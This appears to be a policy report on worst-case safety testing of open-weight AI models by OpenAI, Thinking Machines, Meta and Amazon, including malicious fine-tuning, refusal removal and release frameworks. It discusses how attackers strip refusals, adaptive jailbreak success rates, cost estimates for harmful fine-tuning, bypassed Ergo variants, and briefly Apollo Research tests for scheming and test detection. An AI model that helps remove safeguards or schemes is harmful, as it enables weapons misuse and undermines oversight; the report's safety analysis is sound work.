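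Wallace and colleagues foresaw part of this. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Safe releases would then, they said, require new methods, such as models that resist harmful training, along with better defences in society at large. The results for hardened models in *TamperBench* suggest that methods for making models resist harmful training are not ready.

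### OpenAI's later open releases

OpenAI's rules call for considering fine-tuning when it tests a model whose weights it plans to publish, so its later open releases would show whether malicious fine-tuning became a routine test. The clearest case is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models adapted from gpt-oss to judge whether text breaks a written policy. It is not established whether OpenAI ran a new worst-case test on them, or on any open-weight model it may have released in 2026.

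Skipping the test for gpt-oss-safeguard could be reasonable if OpenAI taught these models only to apply policies and added no biology or hacking data. An attacker would then gain nothing by starting from them instead of the original gpt-oss, so the August 2025 estimate would cover both, with the same weaknesses. This reasoning would not apply to a new, more capable model.

Outside testing doesn't establish how capable the gpt-oss models would become if someone retrained them for harm. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, examined the gpt-oss-safeguard models and concluded that even models fine-tuned with safety in mind need further protection against determined attackers. That conclusion is advice for businesses that want to use the models safely.

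## Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and a smaller one, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. On 31 July, less than a year after OpenAI published gpt-oss, the company explained in a post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, how it had fine-tuned these open-weight models to find out what they could do without safeguards. It credited OpenAI with the framework for this kind of fine-tuning and cited Wallace and colleagues, but its study seems to have followed only part of their method.

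### The two models

According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each fragment of text. It accepts text, images and audio, and produces text. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the model and build products on it. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, several times what gpt-oss-120b needs. Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters, and its compressed version needs at least 180 gigabytes, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). A single top-end Nvidia processor can supply that much. In *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the company describes the smaller model's performance as comparable to Inkling's.

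Neither model was the strongest available, even among open ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company was focusing on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. In the launch post, *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines said it was publishing the weights so that people could customise the model.

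### Internal and outside tests

Thinking Machines assessed the models with internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and the fine-tuning study.

Some of the internal tests covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These tests measured the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Others covered more ordinary misuse, including harmful tasks for a model working as an agent. The company also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. It reports that both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

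The model cards give scores only for refusal tests. Inkling scored 78.0% and Inkling-Small 71.6% on the adversarial prompts in the FORTRESS benchmark, where a higher score appears to mean safer answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight rival, scored 36.0%, and Anthropic's hosted Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. These tests measure the models as released, and Thinking Machines writes that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

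The four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI tried to make the model break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. FAR.AI, which had worked on the study that defeated the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cybersecurity abilities.

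FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to a worst-case estimate, but Thinking Machines summarises all four sets of results in one sentence. It reports that the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models "or, where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Readers can't tell which finding applies to which tester. The company also doesn't say whether FAR.AI worked with a version of Inkling with its refusals removed, as SecureBio did with gpt-oss.

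### What the fine-tuning study measured

Thinking Machines trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its CBRN and cybersecurity tests. It concluded that these helpful-only variants provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Uplift usually means how much a tool helps a person do something, but the company describes model evaluations and mentions no human participants.

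The company describes the work differently in its model cards and its later post. Both model cards refer to "refusal-suppressed variants" meant to estimate latent capability, the ability a model already has. That term accurately describes a helpful-only test. The later post calls the same part of the assessment a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", which sounds like OpenAI's full experiment. The post does make clear that the company used fine-tuning to suppress refusals. The model cards don't specify the method, and a developer can also suppress refusals without fine-tuning, for example by altering a model's internal activity as it runs.

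The table compares the two companies' accounts of their studies.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Thinking Machines, Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Training to remove refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a dangerous field | Biology and hacking | None described |
| Training in web browsing | Yes | None described |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, type not stated |
| Assumed attacker | Skilled, with a seven-figure budget | Not stated |
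| Training data | Described in outline | Not described |
| Scores | Published | Not given |
| Rival models in the comparison | Three, named | Not named |

On this evidence, the Inkling study tested a helpful-only model and did not include domain-specific training. The company may have done more than it described, but nothing in the post or the model cards suggests that it did.

The missing scores make even the helpful-only result hard to interpret. Thinking Machines writes that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", whereas removing gpt-oss's refusals sharply raised its score on long-form questions about biological threats. Perhaps Inkling seldom refused the company's test questions even before fine-tuning, which would fit the company's admission in the model cards that both models sometimes comply with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role play. Or the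 fine-tuning may have left some refusals in place or made the models less capable. OpenAI ruled out both of these problems by reporting refusal rates and general test scores for its modified model. Thinking Machines could report the same measures in two lines of a table without helping an attacker.

The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The post two weeks later described the structure of the assessment but did not give the numbers.

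Thinking Machines argued that releasing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, not that Inkling was below a fixed limit in biology or hacking. The study didn't train Inkling in these fields, but the comparison would still give the right answer if such training would improve Inkling and its rivals by about the same amount. The comparison is fair only if the company also removed the rivals' refusals, and it doesn't say whether it did.

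For hacking, the conclusion is plausible even without the company's scores. GLM-5.2 was already available and clearly better than Inkling at command-line work, and two government institutes have measured its hacking ability. There is less evidence for biology. SimpleQA Verified tests recall of general facts, so it is a poor substitute for a biology test. Inkling scored 43.9% on it, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 38.1% but behind DeepSeek V4 Pro at 57.0%, and Inkling-Small scored 20.6%. If dangerous biology depends heavily on remembered facts, as Thinking Machines suggests, then Inkling-Small is probably less worrying than Inkling, at least without a web browser.

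### Why a comparison with existing models was not enough

Thinking Machines says that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability, or use of images and audio could make harmful abilities easier to use. This goes beyond OpenAI's comparison, at least in principle, because Wallace and colleagues only noted that their scores left out such factors.

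The evidence for accessibility is reasonably good. Inkling-Small has roughly Inkling's general ability but runs on much cheaper hardware, which could have widened access. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model of almost the same size, had the same overall score of 40 on an index of general ability that the company cites.

There is less evidence about images and audio. The company tested whether the models handled harmful prompts with these inputs properly, but it doesn't say whether its CBRN tests included images. Unlike gpt-oss, Inkling could examine a novice's photograph of a failed experiment. But other open-weight models can process images too, and Kimi K2.6 beats Inkling on a general test of visual reasoning by 79.0% to 73.5%. The Inkling models may have been ahead on audio. Inkling-Small outscored MiMo V2.5, the only open rival with audio results in its model card, on all three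 tests. Better audio performance seems unlikely to help someone build a weapon, though it might help with fraud.

The biggest gap in the study is its testing of customisation. Thinking Machines had built its business around customisation and named it as a possible source of risk, yet the only form it describes testing is the removal of refusals. Training Inkling on biology data would have tested this concern directly.

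The company is also interested in filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, and suggests that much of biology rests on particular findings that a model learns from particular documents. It presents this as an open research question. The company says in the model cards only that its data processing may include filtering for safety, so it isn't clear whether Inkling ever learned the most hazardous material. If the company did filter that material out, a helpful-only test would not measure the knowledge an attacker could put back.

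### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access to its models in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. A release might begin with a limited group using the model on the company's own computers, continue with monitored access for the general public, and end with open weights. Fine-tuning through a hosted service would be an intermediate stage, in which customers could train the model on their own data while the company kept the weights, watched for misuse and could revoke access.

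Each stage is meant to help society prepare. Defenders with early access can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it into protective tools. As an example, the company cites the winners of a US government hacking-defence contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers can study the weights directly, including to look for the model's true limits in dangerous fields. Monitored public use can show what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed.

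The proposal addresses a weakness of testing before release: a fixed set of tests can miss things that thousands of users would find. Thinking Machines says the stages don't automatically end in open weights, and that a model it holds back today could become safe to release later as defences improve. But it acknowledges that each expansion of access gives more people the chance to misuse the model, and that the stages must move quickly to keep up with progress in AI.

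Thinking Machines has not yet said what would make it stop. Its post leaves open what evidence should justify the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the choice, and how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans to publish a fuller framework with stop conditions. Until it does, outsiders can check even less than they could with OpenAI, which disclosed one of its thresholds.

Inkling did not go through these stages. According to Axios, its full weights were available at launch, along with fine-tuning on the company's service. Inkling-Small was previewed at the same time, but its weights were withheld for two weeks while the company finished testing.

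### A fine-tuning service for the same model

Thinking Machines' main product is Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models on the company's hardware. This changes what developers should assume about the attacker in a worst-case test, because a Tinker customer can rent much of the training infrastructure that OpenAI assumed an attacker would already have. Thinking Machines says users can also supply their own data and design their own training procedure.

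Fine-tuning can be cheap. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), an entry in a software directory, lists a training price of $1.50 per million tokens (fragments of text) for a later Inkling model, at the shorter of two context lengths. At that price, one pass through a set as large as Li and colleagues' 164,000 hacking examples would cost about $2,500 if each example were 10,000 tokens long. This excludes the cost of making the examples, which takes skill and probably costs far more than the computing. Still, a realistic threat model for Inkling should include attackers with much less money than OpenAI assumed.

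Tinker also gives the company some control, and an attacker who trained a model on weapons material there would be taking a risk. Thinking Machines says that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access but less than open weights. Once the weights are public, though, an attacker could use Tinker to train Inkling on ordinary-looking biology, download the result, and remove the refusals on a private machine. Monitoring each customer's data would not easily catch this.

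Thinking Machines already owned a fine-tuning service for these models, which gave it a convenient way to run the test it left out and measure what a customer might achieve with $10,000 or $100,000 of training.

### Inkling 2 Small

Thinking Machines applied its staged approach to Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model announced on 5 November 2026. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said the model would at first be available only through Tinker. It intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside organisations had finished their safety tests. Customers could fine-tune the model straight away but could not download the results until the weights were public.

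It is not established whether Thinking Machines repeated its fine-tuning study on Inkling 2 Small. The July result can't substitute for a new one, because this model is far more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives it 31 points on the current version of the firm's index of general ability, 18 more than Inkling-Small. It scored 46% on a set of automation tasks, up from 5%, and 56% on research-level physics, up from 34%. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. Stronger Chinese models apparently remained available, so Thinking Machines could still argue that the release added little, but it would need new biology and hacking results to support that.

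The planned timetable also gave the hosted stage only about a week, which is enough to finish a set of tests but hardly enough for defenders to build tools with the model or for patterns of misuse to emerge. The company announced the week of release before the tests were complete, which suggests that it expected the model to pass.

On 20 November the company released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model scores 48.2% on DeepSWE, a programming test, higher than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. For Inkling, the company could argue that people could already download a model at least as strong. That argument is harder to make for Inkling 2 Mini if an attacker has only a laptop, at least for tasks that depend on programming.

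## Meta's decisions on Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta's release of the Muse Spark Open weights in October 2026 was harder to justify than the release of Inkling, which Thinking Machines could argue added little to what people could already download. In April, Meta had rated an earlier version of the same model high-risk in chemistry and biology. It had lowered that rating only because of safeguards that depend largely on Meta running the model itself.

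Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model and used it to power its assistant, Meta AI. The company had published the weights of its earlier Llama models, so this was a change of policy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised new open models in the Muse family. Osmani, a software engineer, wrote that many developers felt the closed release as a loss, but that competition, safety and regulation all gave Meta reason for caution.

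### The April ratings

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" in cybersecurity and in loss of control (people losing the ability to direct an AI system or shut it down). In chemistry and biology, it rated the model high-risk without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them.

Meta wrote in its summary that the model's abilities "likely" reach the high level, but in the main text it wrote without qualification that the model reaches that level without safeguards. Meta said it gave this rating because it could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to one of its threat scenarios, which are descriptions of how an attack could unfold. The high rating therefore means that Meta could not show the model was safe without safeguards. It does not mean Meta showed that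 the model could help someone build a weapon.

Some of the evidence came from tests of bottlenecks, the steps most likely to stop an attacker. Meta ran these tests on Muse Spark and three open-source models it did not name. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
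| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did about as well as Muse Spark overall. Muse Spark's lead in chemistry may be smaller than it looks. The chemistry scores are consistent with a test of only 15 questions, and if so, the lead is two questions. The scores of zero could reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, as gpt-oss's 0% on OpenAI's long-form test did. Meta could have argued from these results that Muse Spark added little to what attackers already had. It rated the model high-risk anyway, so it was judging absolute risk.

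Meta also used two of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI had run on gpt-oss. Muse Spark scored 55.7% on the human pathogen test, where the best version of gpt-oss scored 54.2%, and 54.4% on the molecular biology test, where gpt-oss scored 48.8%. OpenAI had placed gpt-oss below its High level even after malicious fine-tuning. The scores suggest that Meta set its limit lower than OpenAI did, or at least required less evidence before treating a model as dangerous. However, the two companies may have used different versions of the tests, and other results probably mattered more to Meta's rating.

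Meta reports these scores for Muse Spark "as-is", not for a copy fine-tuned on biology. An attacker who could fine-tune the model might make it more capable, so the high rating is closer to a minimum than to a worst-case estimate.

### Why the lower rating applies only to a hosted model

Meta lowered the rating because of three safeguards. Muse Spark refuses dangerous requests, Meta's systems detect and deter people who persistently try to misuse it, and other systems monitor for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. Only the refusals could be part of a downloaded model, because the other two safeguards run on Meta's computers.

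The refusal scores don't fully apply to open weights either. On BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta reports a refusal rate of 98.0%, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta tested the deployed system rather than the model alone, so any filters around the model could have contributed to the score. People who download the weights can remove both the filters and the refusals.

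Attackers may not need to remove the refusals. In a separate test of general content rules, an automated attacker that adapted its prompts over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. Meta can respond to such attacks on its own service, and it fixed most of the weaknesses that an outside team found before launch, but it cannot fix copies that people have downloaded.

Publishing the weights would therefore have returned Muse Spark to roughly the state that Meta had rated high-risk, and someone could also have trained it in biology. The "moderate or lower" rating applies to Muse Spark together with Meta's service, so the rating without safeguards is the better starting point for assessing an open release. In June, Meta (2026) relied on the same safeguards when it released another version, Muse Spark Contemplating, within Meta AI.

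The cybersecurity rating carries over better because it rests mostly on tasks the model could not do. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench challenges in one attempt each, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Muse Spark solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a more realistic test. It scored 43.5% on CyberGym, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6.

Fine-tuning could narrow that last gap. Li and colleagues raised three open-weight models' CyberGym scores by an average of 23.76%. The same gain would take Muse Spark to about 54% if that figure is a relative increase, or to 67%, matching Opus 4.6, if it is in percentage points. Even then, Muse Spark's hacking ability would only have matched that of other open models, because GLM-5.2 had reached that level by the summer.

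### What Meta's framework required

The ratings come from the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta published in April 2026 to govern its most advanced models. It replaced the Llama-era Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous. The table shows the ratings and how their consequences changed.

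| Rating | Meaning in 2026 | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and nothing can reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

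Under the Llama-era framework, a model counted as dangerous mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it would be an essential factor. Since April 2026 a model has needed only to be a material factor, so more models count as dangerous. The older framework also covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, which would have excluded a strong open model that trailed its rivals. The new version is stricter in these respects, but it allows the release of a model with a high rating if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Previously, a high rating meant "do not release".

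That change makes sense for a hosted service, where Meta can add filters and monitor use. For open weights, it makes the outcome depend on whether the safeguards would survive retraining by an attacker. Meta says that when it judges safeguards for an open release, it will consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

The framework also commits Meta to testing for this before release. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to try to find the upper limit of what the model can do. This is essentially the same as OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Meta says its tests "may" include removing refusals, but it commits to training the model in the dangerous field before an open release. OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning only as an example of what to add in that situation, so Meta's written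 commitment is firmer.

Meta is less precise about how much training is enough. It gives no budget for the assumed attacker, no minimum amount of data and no check that the training worked. A weak attempt at training could satisfy Meta's wording and still produce an estimate that is far too low. OpenAI at least assumed a seven-figure budget and published enough scores to show outsiders how little its biology data had added.

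#### Thresholds in cybersecurity and biology

The cybersecurity thresholds are more specific. A model stays at "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. If it does better, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and moves on to harder tests. Breaking into a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off standard defences, for example, would confirm the high rating, as would producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. For an open release, Meta says it will also measure these abilities after fine-tuning.

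Muse Spark probably passed the 75% mark on Cybench before any fine-tuning, since it solved 65.4% of the challenges at the first attempt and the framework allows ten attempts. If so, its low cybersecurity rating depends on the harder tests, where extra training matters most because a single success can be enough to change the rating.

As an example in biology, Meta would accept a model above "moderate or lower" if it refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Within Meta AI, Muse Spark easily exceeded 80% on BioTIER. Neither threshold means much for a downloadable model unless the attacks include fine-tuning, since Hossain and colleagues found they could make every open model they tested comply. Meta says it may demand more where the type of release increases the risk, but it gives no figure for open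 weights.

Meta also promises tighter control over the weights of a high-risk model to prevent theft and tampering, which would make little sense if anyone could download them. Together, these rules make it very hard to publish a model rated high-risk in biology unless Meta can show that it would not pose that risk even if someone retrained it.

Under the framework, a modest update to Muse Spark would inherit its rating and at least equivalent safeguards. A larger update would need a new report. Meta gives moving a model from a hosted service to an open release as an example of a change that would make it update its safety report.

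### The open release in October

During the summer, Meta moved back towards open weights. In August, Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of wide access to AI as the company released a new model for developers, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta also released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. A small model can earn that rating because it lacks dangerous abilities, and the rating would then still apply if someone removed the model's refusals.

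Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can run it, so a user no longer needs a data centre. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 of Muse Spark, and Meta released it with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An attacker would use these methods to retrain it, although retraining such a large model takes far more hardware than running it.

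Meta devotes three short paragraphs of the announcement to safety. It says it gave the model additional safety post-training (further training after the first, general round) because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured. It also says it evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, whose name differs from that of the April document, and that the model met the thresholds for release. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

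### What the announcement leaves open

Extra safety training would make Muse Spark Open refuse more often or more reliably, but a test of those refusals measures only the model as released, not after fine-tuning. Safety training could do more if it removed dangerous knowledge from the model instead of training it to refuse, but Meta does not claim this in the announcement.

The statement about thresholds might summarise a worst-case estimate. If the October framework kept the April commitments, meeting its thresholds would mean that Meta had trained a copy of the model in biology and in hacking and had found the risk acceptable. But the announcement does not show that the October framework kept those commitments, or that Meta carried them out for this model. It also does not make clear whether the detailed results come from the released model, a helpful-only version or one that Meta had fine-tuned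 for harm.

Meta uses its rating labels in two ways, which adds to the uncertainty. In its framework, they describe a model's risk before safeguards, but in the Muse Spark report they also describe the risk that remains afterwards, so Meta can call the same model both high-risk and "moderate or lower". A statement that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds could refer to either rating. For downloadable weights, only the rating before safeguards is of much use.

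A relative of a high-risk model could legitimately have passed in several ways. Meta's April rating was precautionary, and its framework calls for more realistic tests, including studies with human participants, when initial tests raise concern. Those further tests could have shown that the model was less useful to an attacker than Meta had feared. Meta had less reason to wait for them in April, because it could release the model with safeguards.

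The standard could also have changed. In its April framework, Meta considers only catastrophes that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI, which implies a comparison with a world without it. However, the framework defines a human uplift study as one whose control group can use existing AI models. As stronger open models appear, the control group does better, so the measured effect of a new model shrinks. Muse Spark could therefore count as high-risk in April and acceptable in October without becoming less capable. Wallace and colleagues warned about this drift.

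By October there was a fair marginal-risk case for the release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some distance. But he wrote that without it and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western ones, and that American models were still behind. This ranking concerns general ability, so it doesn't show how Muse Spark Open compared with those models in chemistry or biology. In its announcement, Meta relied on its thresholds and did not make the marginal-risk argument.

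Meta's report on the original Muse Spark is dated 20 days after launch, when Meta could still have changed or withdrawn the model if readers had found a serious mistake. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full report, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The April framework allows this because it calls only for a report "in a timely manner". A stricter rule for open weights would require Meta to publish the report before the weights.

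### Meta's case for openness

Meta argues for wide access partly on safety grounds. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg describes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, arguing that there is little historical reason to trust an absolute power to look after everyone else. He also argues that new ideas often come from outsiders, citing two brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly.

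Much of this argument doesn't require open weights, because a hosted model can give billions of people access. The argument about power does require them to some extent, because a company that hosts a model can raise its price, restrict its use or withdraw it, while people who have the weights can continue to use them.

Meta adds in the Muse Spark Open announcement that publishing models helps safety research across the field, and says in its framework that outsiders can inspect an open model and test its abilities. This is an advantage over a closed model, and outside researchers could now run the fine-tuning experiment on Muse Spark Open if they had enough hardware. But they can do so only after the release, too late for a bad result to prevent it.

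The balance-of-power argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers reach them. It is weaker in biology, because access to the same model doesn't provide people with a vaccine, and one successful attacker could do great harm even if nearly all other users are harmless. Meta partly reflects this difference in its framework, where it proposes to weigh the benefits to defenders in cybersecurity but asks for strong evidence in biology that safeguards will hold.

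### The models Meta kept closed

Meta did not open the models it calls its most capable, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). It launched them on 12 October, three days before publishing Muse Spark Open, and customers can use them through Meta's programming interface or its coding tool. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the launch day that Meta had not said whether it would publish their weights. Meta had been equally non-committal in September about Muse Spark 1.3, the version after the one it later opened (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

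By 21 October, Kitson (2026) had reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, had cited security and performance. This fits an older shift in policy. Zuckerberg had sounded more cautious about open releases in a paper on superintelligence, and The Decoder concluded that Meta probably would not publish its most advanced models.

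Holding back the strongest model while opening an older one is a sensible precaution, and it gives Meta time to learn from the hosted versions. But a model isn't safe to publish just because Meta has a stronger one. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk in April, when it was the company's newest model, and launching Muse Wonder did not reduce what an attacker could do with Muse Spark's weights.

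## What Amazon, NVIDIA, Google and Ai2 tested before release

Amazon, NVIDIA, Google and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit) all publish open-weight models, but none of them appears to have reported testing a model by training a copy of it in dangerous fields before release. Meta's April framework at least commits the company to running this test before it publishes a model's weights.

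When a developer publishes no test results, it may have tested the model and kept the results private, decided that the model didn't need a test, or skipped the test without considering whether it was needed. Outsiders can't tell which from the missing results alone. A private test can still stop a dangerous release, although nobody else can check how well the developer ran it. If the developer instead publishes its argument for not testing, anyone can look for mistakes in it, but an unexpected ability could still go undetected. A developer that neither tests nor gives an argument has neither protection.

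METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Amazon, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, but not Ai2. The common elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security to keep outsiders from getting the weights, and restrictions on access to the deployed model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the last two, so it depends much more on the thresholds and on testing the model well enough to know whether it crosses one.

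| Model | Developer on METR's list | Known safety work on the model | Grade of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Ergo (December 2026) | Yes | Safeguards, and a licence term against bypassing them | Not established |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Yes | Safety tasks during reinforcement learning | Not established |
| Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Yes | Questions on weapons-related knowledge | Apparently as released |
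| Ai2's Olmo 3 (November 2025) | No | Benchmarks of responses to harmful prompts | As released |

The Gemma and Olmo entries are for 2025 models, and both developers may have tested later ones differently.

### Amazon's Ergo

Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Like gpt-oss, it handles text but not images. Amazon built it for programming and long agentic tasks.

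Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* covers severe risks from advanced models in CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, and automated AI research. Each field has a critical threshold, and a model that crosses one needs more safeguards or a pause in deployment. Amazon (2026) calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model" in its launch post, so by Amazon's own description the framework applies to it.

Amazon has published assessments under this framework before, for models it keeps on its own computers. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) at Amazon assessed Nova 2.0 Lite in all three fields, following an earlier report on Nova Premier. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers to an international questionnaire, Amazon says that specialist firms and academics test its frontier models for CBRN abilities. It also describes testing the Nova models for their maximal capability.

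"Maximal" suggests a search for the upper limit, but a developer could mean only that it tested the model with good prompts and tools. Such testing may be enough for a model that Amazon hosts, because Amazon controls how customers can change it, but an open release also needs testing with hostile fine-tuning.

It is unclear whether Amazon tested Ergo in the same three fields, or whether any test used a copy with its refusals removed. The framework makes some kind of assessment likely, so a private test seems more likely than none. The 12 benchmarks in Amazon's launch comparison cover programming, science and machine learning, and professional work, and none tests weapons knowledge or hacking.

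One of the 12, the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML, bears on automated AI research. Ergo scored 24.5 on it, compared with 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon published the score as a selling point, but it is also some evidence about one of the company's three dangerous fields. Readers can't tell how close 24.5 is to the critical threshold, because the threshold isn't stated on the same scale.

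#### What the licence can do

Amazon's licence forbids deliberately bypassing the safeguards, so Amazon evidently expected people to try. By 2 December, the day after the release, KIberblick had found variants on Hugging Face whose makers had bypassed them. Using one breaches the licence, which may deter a company but will not deter someone planning a crime.

The ban also covers only deliberate circumvention, and the licence lets people fine-tune Ergo and pass on or sell the result. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a company could accidentally publish a version of Ergo that refuses less often and seemingly stay within the terms.

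Amazon has more influence over large hosting companies. A business that offers Ergo to others through an API needs a separate contract with Amazon once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. The purpose is presumably commercial, but Amazon could use these contracts to require filters or monitoring. It has no similar influence over small hosts or private users.

Amazon also says in the licence that it has not designed or tested Ergo for uses that European law treats as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. Customers can learn from this who is responsible for a bad hiring tool, but not whether Amazon tested the model for weapons risks.

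#### Who could afford to misuse it

The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes, about ten times the size of gpt-oss-120b. A suitable server with eight Nvidia processors sells for $400,000 to $500,000, according to price guides cited in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026). Retraining the whole model would take much more hardware than running it, but an attacker can rent processors and can train a small set of added weights instead of all 1.1 trillion.

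OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget, who could afford to work with Ergo. Someone with a few thousand dollars could rent a server for a while or pay a host that offers an uncensored variant.

A model that costs less to run can make more attempts for the same money, which a comparison of success rates alone would not show. On Amazon's main internal programming test, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro took 21.7 minutes and $1.58. If a hacking task cost about as much as Ergo's programming tasks, the 367 attempts that OpenAI estimated gpt-oss would need to reach its target score would cost roughly $520 per challenge.

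### How Ergo compares with gpt-oss

Amazon did not compare Ergo with gpt-oss, but Nemotron 3 Ultra allows an indirect comparison. When NVIDIA released Nemotron, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it highest in general ability among American open-weight models, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, which would put it above gpt-oss. Ergo then outscored Nemotron on all 12 of Amazon's benchmarks, usually by a wide margin.

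| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Muse Spark Open | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
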